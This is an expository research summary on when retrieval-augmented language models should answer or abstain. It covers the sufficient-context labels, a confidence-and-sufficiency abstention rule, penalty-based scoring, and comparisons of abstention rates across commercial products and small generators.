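A judge that reads passages one at a time can't tell whether they contain enough information together. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed assessing everything in the prompt at once. They call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question.

Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in, and the only passage states that he lives in Paris. That passage is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. If another passage mentions that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient. A pointwise judge might well have discarded the passage about the train.

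The definition doesn't require a reference answer, so a working system can use it. It also doesn't require the plausible answer to be true, so a context that contains only the lifestyle blogs' claim about water and digestion would be sufficient. A context that contains contradictory claims is insufficient unless something in it resolves the contradiction.

To test whether a model can apply the definition, the researchers labelled 115 difficult question-context pairs by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93% of the labels when the prompt included one worked example, and 87% when it didn't. Checking whether the context contained the text of the reference answer matched 81%, but a working system has no reference answer to check. The sample is small, but 93% is far better than most of the results for single passages. This may be partly because asking whether a context meets the definition is more precise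 than asking whether a passage is relevant.

Joren and colleagues then used Gemini's labels to examine how models behave. Giving models retrieved passages made them less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%.

A drop like this is desirable if the passages contain the answers. But when the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer when they should have abstained. These models are now old, though *MARO* (2026) cites a finding from this year that search can still make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions.

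Answering only when the context is sufficient would discard many correct answers, because the leading models of the time answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even with insufficient context. The models had learned some of these answers in training, and sometimes the passages supplied one missing fact and the model had learned the rest.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence in its answer. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

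p(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·confidence + c·sufficient))

Here *sufficient* is 1 or 0, and the method learns the weights *a*, *b* and *c* from questions with known answers. The system answers if p(wrong) is below a chosen threshold and abstains otherwise. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of answers, but a larger share of them should be correct.

Adding the sufficiency label often produced more correct answers than using confidence alone, for the same number of questions answered. The gain was over 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA when it answered about 70% of the questions, and over 10 points for Gemma 2 27B when it answered only the questions it was most confident about. For Gemma on MuSiQue, the method gave the label a weight of zero, so the label made no difference.

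Unlike a filter, this rule never deletes a passage, so a wrong verdict can't take evidence away from the generator, though it can still block a correct answer. If distractors lead the generator to a wrong answer, the rule can withhold that answer but can't correct it.

### Choosing when to abstain

How cautious a system should be depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, give one point for a correct answer, none for an abstention and minus *k* for a wrong answer. If the probability of being correct is *p*, answering scores p − k(1 − p) on average. This is above zero when

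p > k / (k + 1)

With a penalty of 4, the system should answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. A plain accuracy score has no penalty for wrong answers, so under it the system should always guess.

They used this scoring to compare three commercial RAG products on 1,000 factual questions, each asked three times. All three products could search the same 1,000 documents, which didn't contain the answers to 18 of the questions.

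| Product | Accuracy when it answered | Abstained, all questions | Answered when the documents lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 98.0% | 3.3% | 22.2% |
| Gemini | 97.0% | 0.2% | 98.1% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 97.5% | 11.1% | 16.7% |

The products were almost equally accurate when they answered, but they behaved very differently when the documents lacked the answer. Gemini nearly always answered anyway, and 33 of its 53 answers were correct, presumably from memory. Those correct answers would suit a user who wanted facts from any source, but not a company that wanted answers only from its own documents.

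The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and 18 questions is a very small sample. Their product also abstained too often. In pilot runs, a third of its failures were refusals to answer when the retrieved text contained the answer.

### Separating failed searches from needless refusals

A single abstention rate combines sensible refusals after a failed search with needless ones after a successful search. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately for three small generators, three retrievers and three datasets. They count a generator's behaviour as appropriate if it abstains when the search has missed any annotated evidence, or answers correctly when the search has found all of it. The table shows their results for HotpotQA with combined sparse and dense retrieval.

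| Generator | Correct answers | Abstained after a failed search | Abstained after a successful search | Behaved appropriately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 30.4% | 3.9% | 0.5% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31.5% | 27.0% | 2.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32.9% | 46.3% | 3.6% | 50.3% |

The three generators had similar accuracy but differed in how often they abstained. Apertus almost never did, while Qwen abstained after nearly half of the failed searches and rarely when it had the evidence. For these models, answering without evidence was a much more common problem than excessive caution. Across all 27 combinations, generators abstained on at most 7.7% of questions after a successful search and at most 57% after a failed one.

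Some of that may be an artefact of the labels, since a search that misses the annotated passage can return another one that contains the answer. A generator that answers correctly from such a passage would be marked wrong for not abstaining. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) warns that this problem distorts tests of abstention, particularly for good retrievers.

The two failures have different remedies. After a failed search, the system can search again or abstain, but a needless refusal is more likely to need a different prompt or generator.

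Making a system more cautious about false passages can cause it to block many correct answers. When all the passages were correct, Setiawan's check that compared each answer with the closed-book answer blocked 49.8% of the questions that the models had answered correctly without the check. The less strict version, which looked for contradictions in the passages, blocked 31.0%.

Many real questions also have several parts, and the documents may cover only some of them. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests models on questions where they should answer one part and decline another. A single verdict on the whole context doesn't work well for these questions, because the user loses the answerable part if the verdict is "insufficient", and the model may invent the rest if it is "sufficient".
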